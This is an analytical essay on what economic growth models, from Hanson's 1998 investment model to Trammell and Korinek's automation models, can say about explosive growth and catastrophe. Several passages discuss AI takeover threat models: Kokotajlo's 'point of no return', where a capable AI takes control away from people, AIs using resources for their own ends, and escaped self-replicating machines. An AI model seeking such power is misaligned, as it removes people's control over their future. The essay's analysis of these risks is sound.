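# What economic growth models can and cannot say about rapid technological change and catastrophe

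## What growth models count and what they leave out

Economic growth models describe mathematically how an economy's output changes over time, given how much people save, how many of them work and how technology improves. Economists built many of these models to explain the last century or two, when output in the richer countries grew by a few percent a year. Since at least the late 1990s, researchers have also used them more speculatively, to ask whether some new technology could make the world economy grow at least ten times faster. Their answers concern the output of goods and services that people want. A technology could transform the physical world, or wreck it, without adding to that output, so it takes some care to work out what a growth model implies about such a technology.

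### One machine, counted two ways

Suppose a machine can build a copy of itself in a month out of ordinary materials, and every copy can do the same. One machine becomes two after a month, 4,096 after a year and about 17 million after two years.

Suppose people own these machines and want what they make. The owners rent some to builders and farmers to build houses and grow food, and use others to make more machines. Output rises steeply, though probably not 4,096-fold in a year, because the thousandth machine-built shed is worth less to people than the first.

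Suppose the copies escape control. They multiply on the same schedule, but nobody owns or wants them, and they take their raw materials from farms and cities. An economist would record a collapse in output, even though the number of machines would be growing exactly as fast as before.

National accounts count a process as production only if it is under human control. UN Statistics Division's *Other changes in assets and liabilities accounts*, a draft chapter of the 2025 international accounting standard, excludes the natural growth of wild forests and ocean fish because no household, company or government controls it. INSEE's *Production (national accounts)*, a definition from the French statistics office, also excludes natural processes that happen without human control. Nobody wrote these rules with runaway machines in mind, but by analogy, a new machine outside human control would add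 nothing to measured output.

Gross domestic product measures current production. According to the US Bureau of Economic Analysis, the loss of existing buildings and equipment does not directly lower it, except where the loss reduces the capacity to produce. In the escape case, output therefore falls because the farms stop growing food and the cities stop working. While the machines were still consuming wild forest and disused buildings, measured output might hardly change, and it might even rise a little if governments spent heavily on fighting them.

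### The basic terms

"Valued output" here means goods and services that people want, weighted by what they would pay for them. The standard measure for a country is gross domestic product (GDP), and for the world it is gross world product (GWP). The word "real" in front of either marks a figure that statisticians have corrected for changes in prices. Davidson (2021), in *Report on Whether AI Could Drive Explosive Economic Growth*, describes two equivalent ways to think about GWP: the number of people multiplied by their average income, or everything the world economy produces in a year with each thing weighted by its value. It follows that GWP can double because people make twice as many phones, or because they make the same number of phones and each one is worth twice as much. (How well real statistics pick up improvements in quality is a separate problem.)

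*Is a singularity just around the corner?* (Hanson, 1998) defines capital as anything that helps make products people want. A concert is a product, for example, so a musician's skills are capital. Capital can also make more capital, and the speed at which it does so is the rate of return. Economists measure this growth by value, so if the number of machines doubles while the value of each one halves, capital has not grown.

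The growth rate is the percentage by which output rises in a year, and the doubling time is how long output takes to double if that rate holds. For a yearly growth rate *g*, written as a fraction, the doubling time in years is

ln 2 ÷ ln(1 + *g*).

Output growing at 2% a year doubles in 0.693 ÷ 0.0198, or 35 years, and at 30% a year it doubles in 0.693 ÷ 0.262, or about 2.6 years. As a check on the second result, 1.3 × 1.3 × 1.3 is 2.197, so output has more than doubled by the end of the third year.

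| Growth per year | Doubling time | Output after ten years, starting from 1 |
|---|---|---|
| 2% | 35 years | 1.2 |
| 3% | 23 years | 1.3 |
| 20% | 3.8 years | 6.2 |
| 30% | 2.6 years | 13.8 |

Both of the lower rates appear in this literature because some authors count output per person and others count total output. In Hanson's figures for the last few centuries, consumption per person doubles roughly every 35 years and population roughly every 70, which is about 2% and 1% a year. Together these give total growth of about 3% a year, and the world economy is still growing at about that rate. The International Monetary Fund's October forecast for 2026 was 3.1%, according to ABC News' *IMF raises its forecast for world growth this year* (2026).

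Davidson defines explosive growth as GWP growth of 30% a year, about ten times the current rate. Erdil and Besiroglu (2023), in *Explosive Growth from AI Automation*, tighten the definition by requiring GWP in a given year to exceed 130% of its highest value in any earlier year. If a disaster cuts world output from 100 to 50 and a year of recovery then lifts it to 70, output has grown by 40% that year, but the rebound does not count because output is still far below 130.

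### Four combinations

Physical change and growth in valued output can each be fast or slow, which gives four cases.

| | Valued output grows fast | Valued output grows slowly or falls |
|---|---|---|
| **Fast physical change** | Machines that people own multiply and build what people want | Escaped machines consume farms and cities |
| **Slow physical change** | Software and medicines improve enormously, while mines and power plants stay much as they are | The world economy today |

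Most discussions of explosive growth are about the top left case. Davidson illustrates it with electrification, which took place in Britain and the United States from about 1880 to 1950. At ten times the speed, electrifying factories and homes would have taken seven years.

The bottom left case is harder to picture, but it is possible in principle. A new program can run on phones that people already own, and a course of pills weighs a few grams. If people valued such things highly enough, output could grow very fast while the world's steel tonnage and energy use barely changed. But for the whole economy to grow by 30% a year, people would have to value them very highly, since housing, food and transport would presumably keep improving at about their old pace.

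Fast physical change with slow growth in output doesn't require a disaster either. The economist Anton Korinek, who reviewed a draft of Davidson's report, begins *Comments on GWP Growth* by asking "growth in what?" GDP counts final goods, which people consume now or invest in order to consume later. Much of what an AI system would use, such as energy and server maintenance, counts only as an intermediate good used to produce something else. Korinek imagines humans and AIs on two islands that trade with each other. The humans sell oil, and the AIs sell remarkable services based on technology that doubles every year. Human GDP rises only modestly, because those services are a small part of what the humans buy and the humans also have to pay more for energy each year. If the AIs kept a GDP of their own, it would nearly double every year.

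This thought experiment depends on the AIs using most of their resources for their own purposes. Korinek notes that building a server farm counts toward human GDP, as production of a capital good, so a boom in building data centers for human customers would raise the figures. Human GDP and AI output diverge when the AIs' activity no longer serves anyone who appears in the accounts. Korinek considered an AI take-off alongside relative stagnation in human GDP one of the central scenarios.

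### Why a model may stop at valued output

Even so, it isn't a mistake to model only valued output. A growth model needs weights to add up unlike things, such as haircuts and steel. Prices supply those weights, and a thing has a price only if someone wants it enough to give up something else for it.

People who save give up consumption now in exchange for more later, and how much they are willing to save depends on the rate of return. In Hanson's model, the supply of savings and the demand for them from investment projects determine that rate. The escaped machines are not part of this market. They multiply 4,096-fold in a year, but nobody gave up consumption to fund them and nobody collects the proceeds, so their 409,500% growth is not a return on investment. Leaving them out is correct if the question is what it would take for the economy to grow explosively.

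Readers go wrong when they use a model's answer about growth to judge the risk of harm. Hanson's conditions for fast growth require, among other things, that investments on net benefit people other than the investor. A technology that does great harm to bystanders fails this requirement, so the model yields no explosive growth. That may be a sound conclusion about output, but it is not an estimate of how likely the harm is or how quickly it would come.

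### From "no explosive growth" to "no rapid change"

Rapid change here means a fast and large change in the world by any measure, good or bad. Explosive growth is one form of it, so the probability of rapid change is the probability of explosive growth plus the probability of rapid change without explosive growth. A low probability of explosive growth therefore does not imply a low probability of rapid change. In 2021, Davidson gave at least a 10% probability to advanced AI driving explosive growth this century. Someone who chose exactly 10% could consistently put the probability of rapid change at 10% or at 90%.

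Some of the arguments against explosive growth that Erdil and Besiroglu review also count against other kinds of rapid change. If energy or land limits how fast machines can multiply, the limit applies to escaped machines as well as owned ones, so it is also a partial argument against runaway replication. If people prefer goods and services that other people produce, that holds back the output people value but doesn't slow a machine that has no customers. Regulation falls somewhere in between, because it could prevent a dangerous system from being built but would do little to control one that had already escaped.

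An enormous change can also fail to register on either axis of the table, at least at first. In *Against GDP as a metric for AI timelines and takeoff speeds*, Kokotajlo argues that what matters in forecasting AI is a "point of no return", when people lose most of their ability to reduce the risks from it, and that this could arrive years before growth picks up. Automating a large share of the world's jobs requires AI that is cheaper than human workers, but a single very capable system might be enough to become the power behind a political faction, even if it costs a million dollars a day to run. Kokotajlo claims only that the capabilities that speed up an economy may well arrive at a different time from those that take control away from people.

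Kokotajlo uses the European conquests as a historical example. By 1700 European powers ruled most of the Americas, the Philippines and the East Indies, and they dominated the oceans. Yet world output still appeared to be on the trend it had followed since antiquity, and its growth did not really pick up until around 1850. The conquests are good evidence that power can change hands on a vast scale without a surge in output. Kokotajlo warns against relying heavily on such analogies, and this one has an obvious weakness as evidence about speed, because the conquests took about two centuries overall. Cortés's conquest of Mexico, which took two years, is a better example of a rapid shift in power.

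### Two meanings of "transformative"

Definitions of "transformative AI" show the same split. Open Philanthropy, a grant-making organization since renamed Coefficient Giving, adopted the term for the AI systems it was most concerned about. Karnofsky (2016), in *Some Background on Our Views Regarding Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, defines it by the size of the change: AI that brings about a transition comparable to, or more significant than, the agricultural or industrial revolution. Because that leaves much to judgment, Karnofsky adds a more detailed definition that AI can meet in any of three ways. The first is to be able to do, unaided, all the work of the scientists behind another technology that sets off such a transition. The second is to be able to do most of the full-time jobs that existed in 2016, at about the cost of employing people. The third is to be a technology, such as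 surveillance or autonomous weapons, that itself becomes the main driver of such a transition. Output might grow in this third case, but the definition doesn't require it.

Muehlhauser, in *What Open Philanthropy Means by “Transformative AI”*, reports that most people who encountered the definition underestimated how large a change on the scale of the industrial revolution is. To show the scale, he charts six measures across recorded history: life expectancy, GDP per person, extreme poverty, energy use per person, capacity to make war and the share of people living in democracies. On these charts, the change after the industrial revolution is far larger than the effects of the Black Death and both world wars. Only GDP per person measures output, and one of the other measures, war-making capacity, rises with the power to destroy. A catastrophe followed by recovery is easy to miss on the charts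 because it leaves only a small mark on lines that run for thousands of years.

World economic growth rose from roughly 0.1% a year before 1700 to roughly 1% after 1850, a tenfold acceleration. Ajeya Cotra, a colleague of Davidson's, used this to define transformative AI as software that speeds up growth by the same factor, from today's 2–3% a year to 20–30%. Her definition assumes that people use the software wherever doing so would be profitable, so an AI system that a government kept locked away could qualify even if actual growth never changed. Davidson's shorter paraphrase, AI that drives gross world product to grow at about 20–30% a year, leaves out this assumption.

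If the technology is widely used, anyone can check Cotra's definition against published figures. Karnofsky's covers more of what people worry about, but two observers of the same decade might disagree over whether the transition had happened. Kokotajlo weighs a similar trade-off in defining the speed of an AI "takeoff", and prefers a loose definition that captures what matters to a precise one based on GWP. The choice of definition also affects what a forecast covers. Davidson reports that Cotra's draft put the probability of transformative AI at about 50% by 2050 and 80% by 2100. Those figures cover technology that could raise growth to 20–30% a year, but not AI whose main effect is to concentrate power or cause destruction, which Karnofsky's definition could include.

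## Hanson's 1998 investment model of explosive growth

### The 1996 dispute over self-copying factories

In September 1996, subscribers to Extropians, a mailing list for people who hoped technology would free humanity from its biological limits, were arguing about molecular nanotechnology. This proposed technology would use tiny machines to build objects atom by atom, including copies of the machines themselves. One subscriber, Lyle Burkhead, expected that factories would still have expensive equipment and owners who wanted to recover their investment. Hanson (1996), in *The Singularity and Nanotechnology*, called this the simplest scenario to expect and said anyone who expected something else should have to argue for it.

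Clemmensen (1996), in *Re: The Singularity and Nanotechnology*, responded to the challenge by arguing that if a household machine can make anything from a design, some matter and some energy, then making an item at home should cost less than shipping it from a factory. People could leave the global economy and live lavishly on free designs and sunlight. Energy, goods transport, construction, manufacturing and farming would disappear as industries, and so would most of banking, because it exists to support commerce. Clemmensen expected crude nanotechnology to lead very quickly to sophisticated nanotechnology, so the old economy would collapse before a new one could form.

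Hanson replied that physical production is only part of what goods cost, because companies also have to invent products, retool for them and market them. In a follow-up, he put production, including the labor to run it, at about 15% of US GDP, apparently from memory. *Social Implications of Nanotech*, a later post of his, gives the same 15% as manufacturing's share of the cost of most consumer goods, and adds that only about a third of this pays for physical capital. If manufacturing became free and every other cost stayed the same, the resources it now uses could go into other things, and output would rise by about 18% (1 ÷ 0.85 ≈ 1.18). This one-time gain would equal five or six years of growth at 3%.

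Hanson's opponents did not think the other costs would stay the same. Clemmensen answered that a general-purpose machine retools itself, and that people might swap designs the way cooks swap recipes. In the same thread, Artym (1996) complained that Hanson kept evading the main point, which was that the means of production would become cheap along with the products, removing the trade that drives the economy. Sandberg (1996), also in that thread, said that an assembler could build an identical assembler, but that a better one, or one for use in space or in the bloodstream, would take some work and expertise.

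Clemmensen and Hanson also disagreed about speed. Clemmensen could think of nothing that would slow adoption except the economic disruption itself, since each generation of the technology would help to build the next. Hanson accepted that there was feedback, but argued that this alone didn't show how fast change would be, and that designing and testing such complex machines takes time. In another exchange, he said a self-reproducing machine would be "pretty uninteresting" if it doubled every twenty years.

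About a week into the argument, Hanson (1996), in *One NanoDream, Deconstructed*, listed the assumptions behind the optimists' scenario. It assumes that a device smaller than a house can copy itself in under a year from what an acre of land provides, that nobody strictly enforces copyright on the design, and that the law protects land ownership strictly and cheaply. Under these assumptions, almost everyone who owns an acre should have a device within a hundred copying times. Hanson had little doubt that such a device would eventually be possible, but questioned whether all the other assumptions would still hold by then. Landowners might need expensive defenses, most people might prefer to live in cities, and a population explosion of "uploads", human minds running on computers, might leave far less than an acre each.

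Hanson's list also includes two physical disasters. Solar collectors might dim the sun, and the atmosphere might lose its oxygen and carbon dioxide. Hanson gives these only as reasons why people might not end up living comfortably on an acre each. Both reasons are sound, but the loss of atmospheric oxygen would change the world far more than the changes Clemmensen described.

### Supply and demand for capital

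Hanson posted *Why growth may stay slow* (Hanson 1998), a short version of a more general argument, to the mailing list in March 1998. The full paper, which came out that June, treats the rate of return as a price set by supply and demand.

Savers supply capital, and they save a larger share of their income only if they expect a higher return. Demand for capital comes from investment projects, which Hanson imagines ranked from best to worst. Savers fund projects in that order until they reach one that yields only just the return they require. The return on this last funded project sets the market return.

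Most of the paper's conclusions follow from the shape of the supply curve, which is nearly flat over a wide range and then turns sharply upward. It is flat at first because the return that savers require depends mainly on how much they discount the future, which Hanson argues evolution has largely fixed. The economy therefore has a slow mode and a fast mode. In the slow mode, better technology creates more projects worth funding, so people save more, but the return barely moves. In the fast mode, the savings rate is already near its maximum, so better technology raises the return itself, and growth rates can become very high.

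Suppose savers will fund any project that returns at least 5%, and the available projects return 50%, 20%, 8%, 5% and 4%. They fund the first four. If an invention raises the best project's return from 50% to 100%, the worst funded project still returns 5%, so the market return stays at 5%.

Hanson argues that projects as good as the 50% one rarely last, because almost nobody has a long-term right to undertake them. This is his reply to the objection that whoever owns such a project will get rich, reinvest the profits and make the whole economy grow faster. When the paper appeared, Microsoft's dominance in operating systems gave it many attractive investments. But the race to become the dominant operating system had once been open, and competitors tried harder because they could foresee the later profits. In general, a project becomes gradually more attractive as technology improves and markets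 grow, and somebody starts it as soon as it promises a competitive return, even though it might have returned far more if everyone had waited. The race uses up that extra value, which leaves the average return at about the market return.

A technology that greatly improves a moderate number of projects may therefore have no effect on growth, at least if investors expect it. To affect growth, it has to improve the worst project that anyone funds, so it has to be useful almost everywhere.

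Even a technology that is useful almost everywhere can be held back, because most production needs many inputs, such as land, energy, specialized labor, distribution and regulatory approval, and any input that improves more slowly than the rest becomes a bottleneck. Hanson observed that even nearly free electricity generation would have only a minor short-term effect, because most of the price consumers pay for electricity covers transporting it. In 1998, computer hardware was rapidly getting cheaper, but training people who understood both computers and a particular business was not. Hanson concluded that a single new technology was unlikely to push the economy quickly into the fast mode, though many technologies together might do so over several decades.

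### The four equations

The paper's appendix turns this argument into a small model with eight quantities.

| Symbol | Meaning | Value for 1995 |
|---|---|---|
| *g* | growth of consumption per person, per year | 2% |
| *n* | growth of world population, per year | 1.4% |
| *p* | discount rate: how much less people value something for each year they must wait | 3% |
| *a* | risk aversion: how quickly extra consumption loses its value as people get richer | 1 |
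| *r* | market rate of return | 5% |
| *s* | savings: the share of the world's capital that is making more capital | 34% |
| *A* | total return on the worst funded project, after wear and tear | 10% |
| *i* | internality: the fraction of the total return that the investor receives | 50% |

Four equations connect them:

- Supply of capital: *r* = *p* + *ag*
- Demand for capital: *A* = *A*(*s*)
- Rental of capital: *r* = *iA*
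- Accounting: *g* + *n* = *sA*

In the supply equation, savers want a return of *p* for waiting, plus extra because they expect to be richer later, when another dollar will matter less to them. With *a* = 1, another dollar is worth half as much to a person who consumes twice as much. Hanson derives the values of both *a* and *p* from evolution. For *p*, he reasons that a child carries half of a parent's genes, so natural selection should favor parents who value resources for a child one generation from now half as much as resources for themselves today. Halving every 23 years works out to a discount rate of 3% a year.

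In the demand equation, the return on the worst project that gets funded is a function, *A*(*s*), of how much people save. This function contains all of the technology in the model.

Internality, *i*, is the ratio of the investor's return to the project's total return. If a project returns 10% in total, but competitors copy the idea and get half the benefit, the investor receives 5% and *i* is 0.5. If the investor gains 12% while pollution costs the neighbors 2%, the total is again 10%, and *i* is 1.2. Investment benefits outsiders on balance when *i* is below 1 and harms them when it is above 1.

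By the accounting equation, if 34% of the world's capital is making more capital at 10% a year, the whole stock grows by 3.4% a year. Population growth accounts for 1.4 points of this, and growth in consumption per person accounts for the other 2. The 34% savings rate is much larger than the one in ordinary statistics because it includes education and other investment in people.

To solve the model, put *iA* in place of *r* in the supply equation, and *sA* − *n* in place of *g*:

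*iA* = *p* + *a*(*sA* − *n*).

Collecting the terms in *A* gives

*A* = (*p* − *an*) ÷ (*i* − *as*),

and since *g* = *sA* − *n*, it follows that

*g* = (*sp* − *in*) ÷ (*i* − *as*).

The paper has two minor errors here, neither of which affects the argument. Its printed formula, *g* = *s*(*p* − *n*) ÷ (*i* − *as*), gives 3.4% for 1995, which is total growth, *g* + *n*. The formula derived above gives 2.0%, which matches the paper's table. The paper also states the condition *p* < *an*, but this should be *p* > *an*, since its values are 3% for *p* and 1.4% for *an*.

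With the 1995 values, *g* is (0.34 × 0.03 − 0.5 × 0.014) ÷ (0.5 − 0.34), or 0.0032 ÷ 0.16, which is 2%. In the next table, savings rise while *p*, *a*, *n* and *i* stay the same.

| Savings *s* | Total return on worst project *A* | Market return *r* | Growth per person *g* |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.34 | 10% | 5% | 2% |
| 0.45 | 32% | 16% | 13% |
| 0.475 | 64% | 32% | 29% |
| 0.49 | 160% | 80% | 77% |

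With population growth added, total growth in the third row is about 30% a year, the threshold for explosive growth. Between the first row and the last, savings rise by less than half, while the return on the worst project has to rise sixteenfold. Saving more would therefore not be enough to bring the economy close to the fast mode. The economy would also need a technology that makes even the least promising investment in the world pay off in a year or two.

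Growth becomes so sensitive near *s* = 0.5 because savers require a higher return when consumption grows faster. When *A* rises by one point, investors receive *i* points more, but consumption also grows *s* points faster, so savers require *as* points more to keep saving. In 1995, *i* was 0.5 and *as* was 0.34, so a moderate return was enough. At *s* = 0.49, the increase in the return savers require offsets nearly all of each improvement, so they keep saving only if the return is enormous.

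### What fast growth requires

Hanson uses "singularity" to mean growth in consumption per person far above the discount rate. For *g* to become very large while *p* and *n* stay small, *i* − *as* has to be close to zero, so savings have to be close to *i*/*a*. Savings can't exceed 100%, so *i* has to be less than *a*. With *a* = 1, this means that investment has to benefit outsiders on balance. The worst project that gets funded must also still return far more than *p* when people save that much.

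With *a* = 1, the formula for *A* can be rearranged to *s* = *i* − (*p* − *n*) ÷ *A*. If technology makes *A* very large, savings (*s*) therefore move close to the internality parameter (*i*) without anyone aiming for it. Hanson writes that savings must be "carefully balanced" near *i*, but the other two conditions are the demanding ones.

Hanson also used the model to estimate when the fast mode might arrive. The growth figures in this table are historical estimates, and the last two columns come from the model.

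| Year | Nations in the data | *g* | *n* | *r* | *s*/*i* |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1750 | 2 | 0.0% | 0.4% | 3.0% | 13% |
| 1825 | 7 | 0.8% | 0.5% | 3.8% | 34% |
| 1905 | 29 | 1.3% | 0.9% | 4.3% | 50% |
| 1995 | over 100 | 2.0% | 1.4% | 5.0% | 68% |

The ratio *s*/*i* rises by about 0.2 percentage points a year. Fast growth begins as the ratio approaches 100%, which it would reach around 2150 if it kept rising at this rate. Hanson called this outcome possible but not obvious.

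### How well the assumptions hold

The date is the weakest part of the paper. Bostrom, then a philosopher at the London School of Economics, announced the paper to the mailing list in *Volume 2 of the JTH!* (Bostrom 1998), invited open peer commentary, and wrote the first comment. He pointed out that the trend has only three data points without the one for 1750, which Hanson describes as very crude, and asked how much the date would move if the parameters changed. Hanson did not dispute the criticism. He had included the extrapolation mainly to show where the economy had been within the model, and he did not expect better data to support a straight line.

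Bostrom's question can be answered from the paper's own figures. Nobody measured the savings in the table. Dividing the accounting equation by the rental equation shows that *s*/*i* is (*g* + *n*) ÷ *r*, which is total growth divided by *p* + *ag*. The trend therefore depends on the assumed discount rate, *p*, which comes from an argument about genes. Extending the line from 1825 through 1995 puts the singularity at about 2155 if *p* is 3%, about 2060 if it is 2%, and about 2245 if it is 4%.

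Growth since 1995 has not followed the line either. World population growth has slowed to a little under 1% a year, and the International Monetary Fund forecast total growth of 3.1% for 2026. These figures give an *s*/*i* of about 60%, compared with 74% on the trend. A single year is weak evidence, but the ratio has probably fallen rather than risen.

In the reply to Bostrom, Hanson mentioned working on a different model of long-run growth. *The Economics of Science Fiction*, Hanson's page of papers on such questions, summarizes the result from September 1998, which was that a faster growth mode might arrive within about 50 years if history is a guide. This date differed by a century from the one Hanson had extrapolated a few months earlier.

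The assumption of fixed preferences affects more than the date, because the whole supply curve depends on it. Bostrom suggested that people in 1750 may have saved less because plague, political upheaval or a greedy monarch was more likely to rob them of the proceeds. Hanson agreed that this made sense and that the model left it out. In *The Paradox of Doom*, Growiec and Prettner (2025) modeled the risk of human extinction as a source of impatience. They found that the discount rate must include this risk, whereas people can partly or fully hedge against their own deaths by having children. On their account, a dangerous technology would raise *p*. In Hanson's equations with *a* = 1, growth per person is *iA* − *p*, so if the return on the worst project stays the same, each extra percentage point of impatience lowers growth by one point. This would be a serious loss at today's 2% growth but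 hardly noticeable at 77%.

The supply curve also has this shape only while population grows more slowly than *p*/*a*, which is 3% a year. Human populations rarely grow faster than that for long. Uploads might, since software can be copied quickly, but the model doesn't specify whether *n* includes them. If it does, total output could grow explosively simply because there were more consumers every month. The paper defines a singularity by consumption per person, so this growth would not qualify as one.

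The equations have only one kind of capital, which is a bigger simplification than it looks because the bottleneck argument is about many different inputs that need one another. A bottleneck can enter the equations only by lowering *A*(*s*). Hanson says that the demand curves in the paper's diagram are fictitious. The equations show how good the worst project would have to become, but the claim that no single technology is likely to make it that good rests on the examples about electricity and computer training. In *Re: Economic Growth Assuming Machine Intelligence*, Hanson (1998) later acknowledged a related difficulty with models like this one, in which growth comes from investment inside the model. He wrote that economists agree less on how to build them, and that it is easier to get varied growth rates out of them.

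One technology, AI that can do nearly any job, does look broad enough. Finney (2004), in *Robin Hanson*, forwarded a new essay by Hanson to the successor of the old mailing list and asked how to reconcile it with the 1998 paper. In the essay, Hanson predicts that machines able to do almost everything people do could bring about a new mode of growth. His reasoning fits the 1998 paper's conditions fairly well. Land and energy take only a small part of people's budgets, so making them cheaper changes little, but about 70% of world income pays for human labor. Machines that replaced labor would improve nearly every project, including the worst one, and their number could grow as fast as the economy needed. Hanson worked this out in a separate model of machine intelligence, published in 2001. The 1998 paper's doubts about single technologies therefore apply much less to this kind of AI than to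 cheap factories and faster computers.

### What counts as growth

Before the paper came out, Clemmensen (1998) questioned its scope in *Re: Why growth may stay slow*, suggesting that the slow economic growth Hanson described and the explosive technical growth Clemmensen described might happen at the same time, because technical products lose value quickly as better ones replace them. Hanson had already acknowledged this possibility, writing that if productivity can improve very quickly while returns on investment stay low, then the argument for low returns does not imply slow growth in productivity.

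Billy Brown made a similar point in the published commentary in February 1999. Brown argued that computers had improved enormously with modest economic effects, and that if nanotechnology did the same for other goods, a car might cost a few pennies while the growth figures stayed modest. Brown concluded that economic growth would be a poor guide to human benefit. Hanson replied that economics can study any benefit people perceive, and that official statistics, despite their gaps, would not miss a collapse in the price of most material goods. The dispute was over whether prices would fall that fast. Brown conceded two weeks later, having used "economic growth" to mean the government's published figures, whereas Hanson meant anything that improves human welfare.

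This settled the question for changes that bring benefits, but Brown and Hanson did not discuss changes that make nobody better off. In Hanson's debate that September (Hanson 1998, *Singularity: Human AI to superhuman*), Eliezer Yudkowsky, who expected machine intelligence to improve itself very rapidly, rejected world growth as a measure altogether.

### Where harm enters the model

Bostrom is the only commenter who mentions harm. He argued that superintelligence and nanotechnology, which would probably arrive close together, have the very broad range of uses that Hanson requires. He found it harder to predict whether they would benefit or harm people who had not invested. The social effects might be so dramatic that the model would no longer apply, because property rights might be unenforceable or there might no longer be many competing economic agents. Hanson doubted that early breakthroughs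 would lead so quickly to more advanced ones, and was fairly confident that many competing agents would remain. He argued that losing property rights might change some parameters dramatically but would not invalidate the model.

The equations show this for ordinary theft. If thieves took half of what investors now receive, *i* would fall from 0.5 to 0.25. With *A* still at 10%, the market return would be 2.5%, which is less than the 3% people want for waiting, so consumption per person would shrink by 0.5% a year.

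Harm to outsiders can limit growth by raising *i* above *a*. Suppose *a* = 1 and investment harms outsiders enough to make *i* 1.2. Even as savings approach 100%, the formula gives growth of only 6.6% a year. At *i* = 1.05, the limit would be about 31%, so slight net harm still leaves room for explosive growth. The limit also depends on *a*. If *a* were 2, steady growth could be very fast even if investment harmed outsiders on balance.

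The outcome beyond the limit is less clear than the paper suggests. If *i* = 1.2 and a technology has a total return of 20%, investors receive 24%, and at that return they want their consumption to grow by 21% a year. Capital per person can grow by 18.6% at most, even if people save everything. The equations then have no steady solution, which does not mean that growth would be slow. So the rule that harmful investment excludes fast growth applies only to steady paths, and we can infer little from it about what such an economy would do in its first few years.

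The internality figure is also an average over all the projects people try. An economy could have an average *i* of 0.5, meet every condition for fast growth, and still contain one project that ends in disaster.

Hanson's reading of the ratio *i* works only when the total return is positive, which it isn't for the most dangerous projects. For example, an investment of 100 might have a 99% chance of earning the investor 10 and a 1% chance of destroying his 100 along with 5,000 belonging to other people. The investor expects to gain 8.9, a better return than the market's 5%, and will go ahead if nobody can make him pay for the damage. Outsiders expect to lose 50. The total return is therefore −41.1, and *i* is 8.9 ÷ −41.1, or about −0.2, which is below 1 even though the project does outsiders great harm.

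In this example the risk is part of a project that somebody chose to fund, so it lowers the expected return. But the accident itself is not an investment project. A machine that copied itself out of control would be outside the capital market, so it would have no *s* and no *r*, and its speed would depend on the energy and materials it could reach and on what people did to stop it. None of the three commentators mentioned accidents or machines of this kind, and neither did Hanson in replying to them.

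## Growth models of automated production and research

In their review *Economic Growth under Transformative AI* (2023, revised 2025), Trammell and Korinek ask how fast an economy would grow if machines could do people's work in production, research, or both. When they write that machines "self-replicate", they mean a form of ordinary investment, in which somebody owns a machine, pays for its copies and sells what the copies make.

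### Machines that can do any job

A second excavator is of little use to a builder who has only one driver. In most of today's economy, labor and capital need each other in this way, so the supply of labor holds output back however many machines people build. AI would change this if it made the two gross substitutes, meaning that plenty of capital could keep output growing without more labor. Trammell and Korinek illustrate the change with the extreme case, in which a machine can do anything a worker can:

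*Y* = *AK* + *BL*.

*Y* is output per year, *K* is the number of machines and *L* is the number of workers. One worker produces *B* in a year and one machine produces *A*. If we measure output in machines, *A* is the number of machines that one machine can build in a year.

If machines never wear out, their owners reinvest all the output, and *A* stays at 1, the stock of machines doubles every year, which is exponential growth. If *A* instead starts at 1 and better designs raise it by one each year, the stock doubles in the first year, triples in the second and quadruples in the third.

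| Year | Machines if *A* stays at 1 | Machines if *A* rises by 1 each year |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | 2 | 2 |
| 2 | 4 | 6 |
| 3 | 8 | 24 |
| 4 | 16 | 120 |
| 5 | 32 | 720 |

In the right-hand column the growth rate keeps rising, so growth is faster than exponential. Trammell and Korinek expect *A* to rise because, once labor no longer holds production back, inventors earn more by improving machines than by making workers more productive. The workers' contribution, *BL*, becomes a negligible part of output, and labor's share of income falls toward zero, although wages could rise or fall.

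Exponential growth need not be explosive, however. If owners reinvest a share *s* of output and a fraction *d* of the machines wears out each year, the stock of machines eventually grows at *sA* − *d*. With 25% reinvested and 10% wearing out, growth of 30% a year requires *A* to be 1.6, so each dollar of machines would have to produce $1.60 a year, earning back its cost in seven and a half months. The US economy produces far less, about 41 cents a year per dollar of capital ($29 trillion from roughly $70 trillion), and workers contribute much of this.

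People might save more if returns were higher. Trammell and Korinek use the same equation for savers as Hanson's 1998 model, but their investors receive the whole return instead of half. With Hanson's discount rate of 3% and risk aversion of 1, a return of 33% is enough for consumption to grow by 30% a year. These savers would consume 3% of their wealth each year, so about 91% of output would be new machines. The machines count as valued output because their owners expect to consume what the machines later produce.

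Machines could also multiply quickly without raising consumption much. Suppose they can build more machines unaided, but restaurants and nurseries still need people. In one version of the model, consumption grows only a third as fast as the stock of machines (in continuously compounded rates), so 60% more machines a year means about 17% more consumption. If consumer goods depend more strictly on labor, slow improvements in what each worker can do limit consumption growth. Trammell and Korinek set the first version aside because it depends on a special mathematical form. But it shows that self-replicating machines can be entirely under their owners' control and still add only modestly to what people consume.

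### A fixed supply of land

Robots take up space, and people can't make more land. To model this constraint, Trammell and Korinek add an input in fixed supply, which they call land for short, and assume that it always receives the same share of income.

In the long run, output in this model grows for two reasons. Technology improves at a rate *g_A*, and the capital stock grows as fast as output does, which adds to output in proportion to capital's share of income, *c*. So the growth rate of output, *g*, is *g_A* + *cg*, which gives

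*g* = *g_A* ÷ (1 − *c*).

Before automation, capital receives about 33% of income. If machines take over all the work and land receives 5% of income, capital's share rises to 95%. Output growth then rises from 1.5 times the rate of technological progress to 20 times, so if technology improves 1% a year, growth would rise from 1.5% to 20% a year.

Growth is exponential again in this model, even though technology keeps improving, and its speed depends heavily on land's share.

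| Land's share of income | Growth after full automation, with technology improving at 1% a year |
|---|---|
| 20% | 5% |
| 10% | 10% |
| 5% | 20% |
| 2% | 50% |

The assumption that this share stays constant matters even more. If machines substitute for land less easily than this assumption implies, landowners receive a growing part of income as machines multiply, and land eventually limits growth. Trammell and Korinek consider this a distant prospect. Natural resources receive less than 5% of income today, their share is not noticeably rising, and human energy use is less than one five-thousandth of the solar energy reaching Earth's surface. But they acknowledge that the share may have stayed low only because people kept finding ways to use resources more efficiently. If those discoveries became too hard to make, growth could slow again even in a fully automated economy, though only after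 a substantial period of acceleration.

Erdil and Besiroglu ask how long such a period could last. People have built on about 1.5 million of the 100 million square kilometers of habitable land. If output needed land in strict proportion, it could grow about 67-fold before the land ran out. At 30% growth a year, that would take 16 years.

### Hanson's 2001 estimate

An early version of this result appears in *Economic Growth Given Machine Intelligence* (Hanson, 2001). Hanson's economy uses labor, ordinary computers and other capital, which contribute to output with weights of 25%, 2% and 50%. These add up to 77%, so doubling every input less than doubles output. Hanson chose these weights to keep the estimate conservative. He also assumes that population grows by 1.5% a year, general technology improves by 1% a year, and computer prices halve every two years, a continuously compounded decline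 of 34.7% a year.

While machines are too expensive to replace people, growth is

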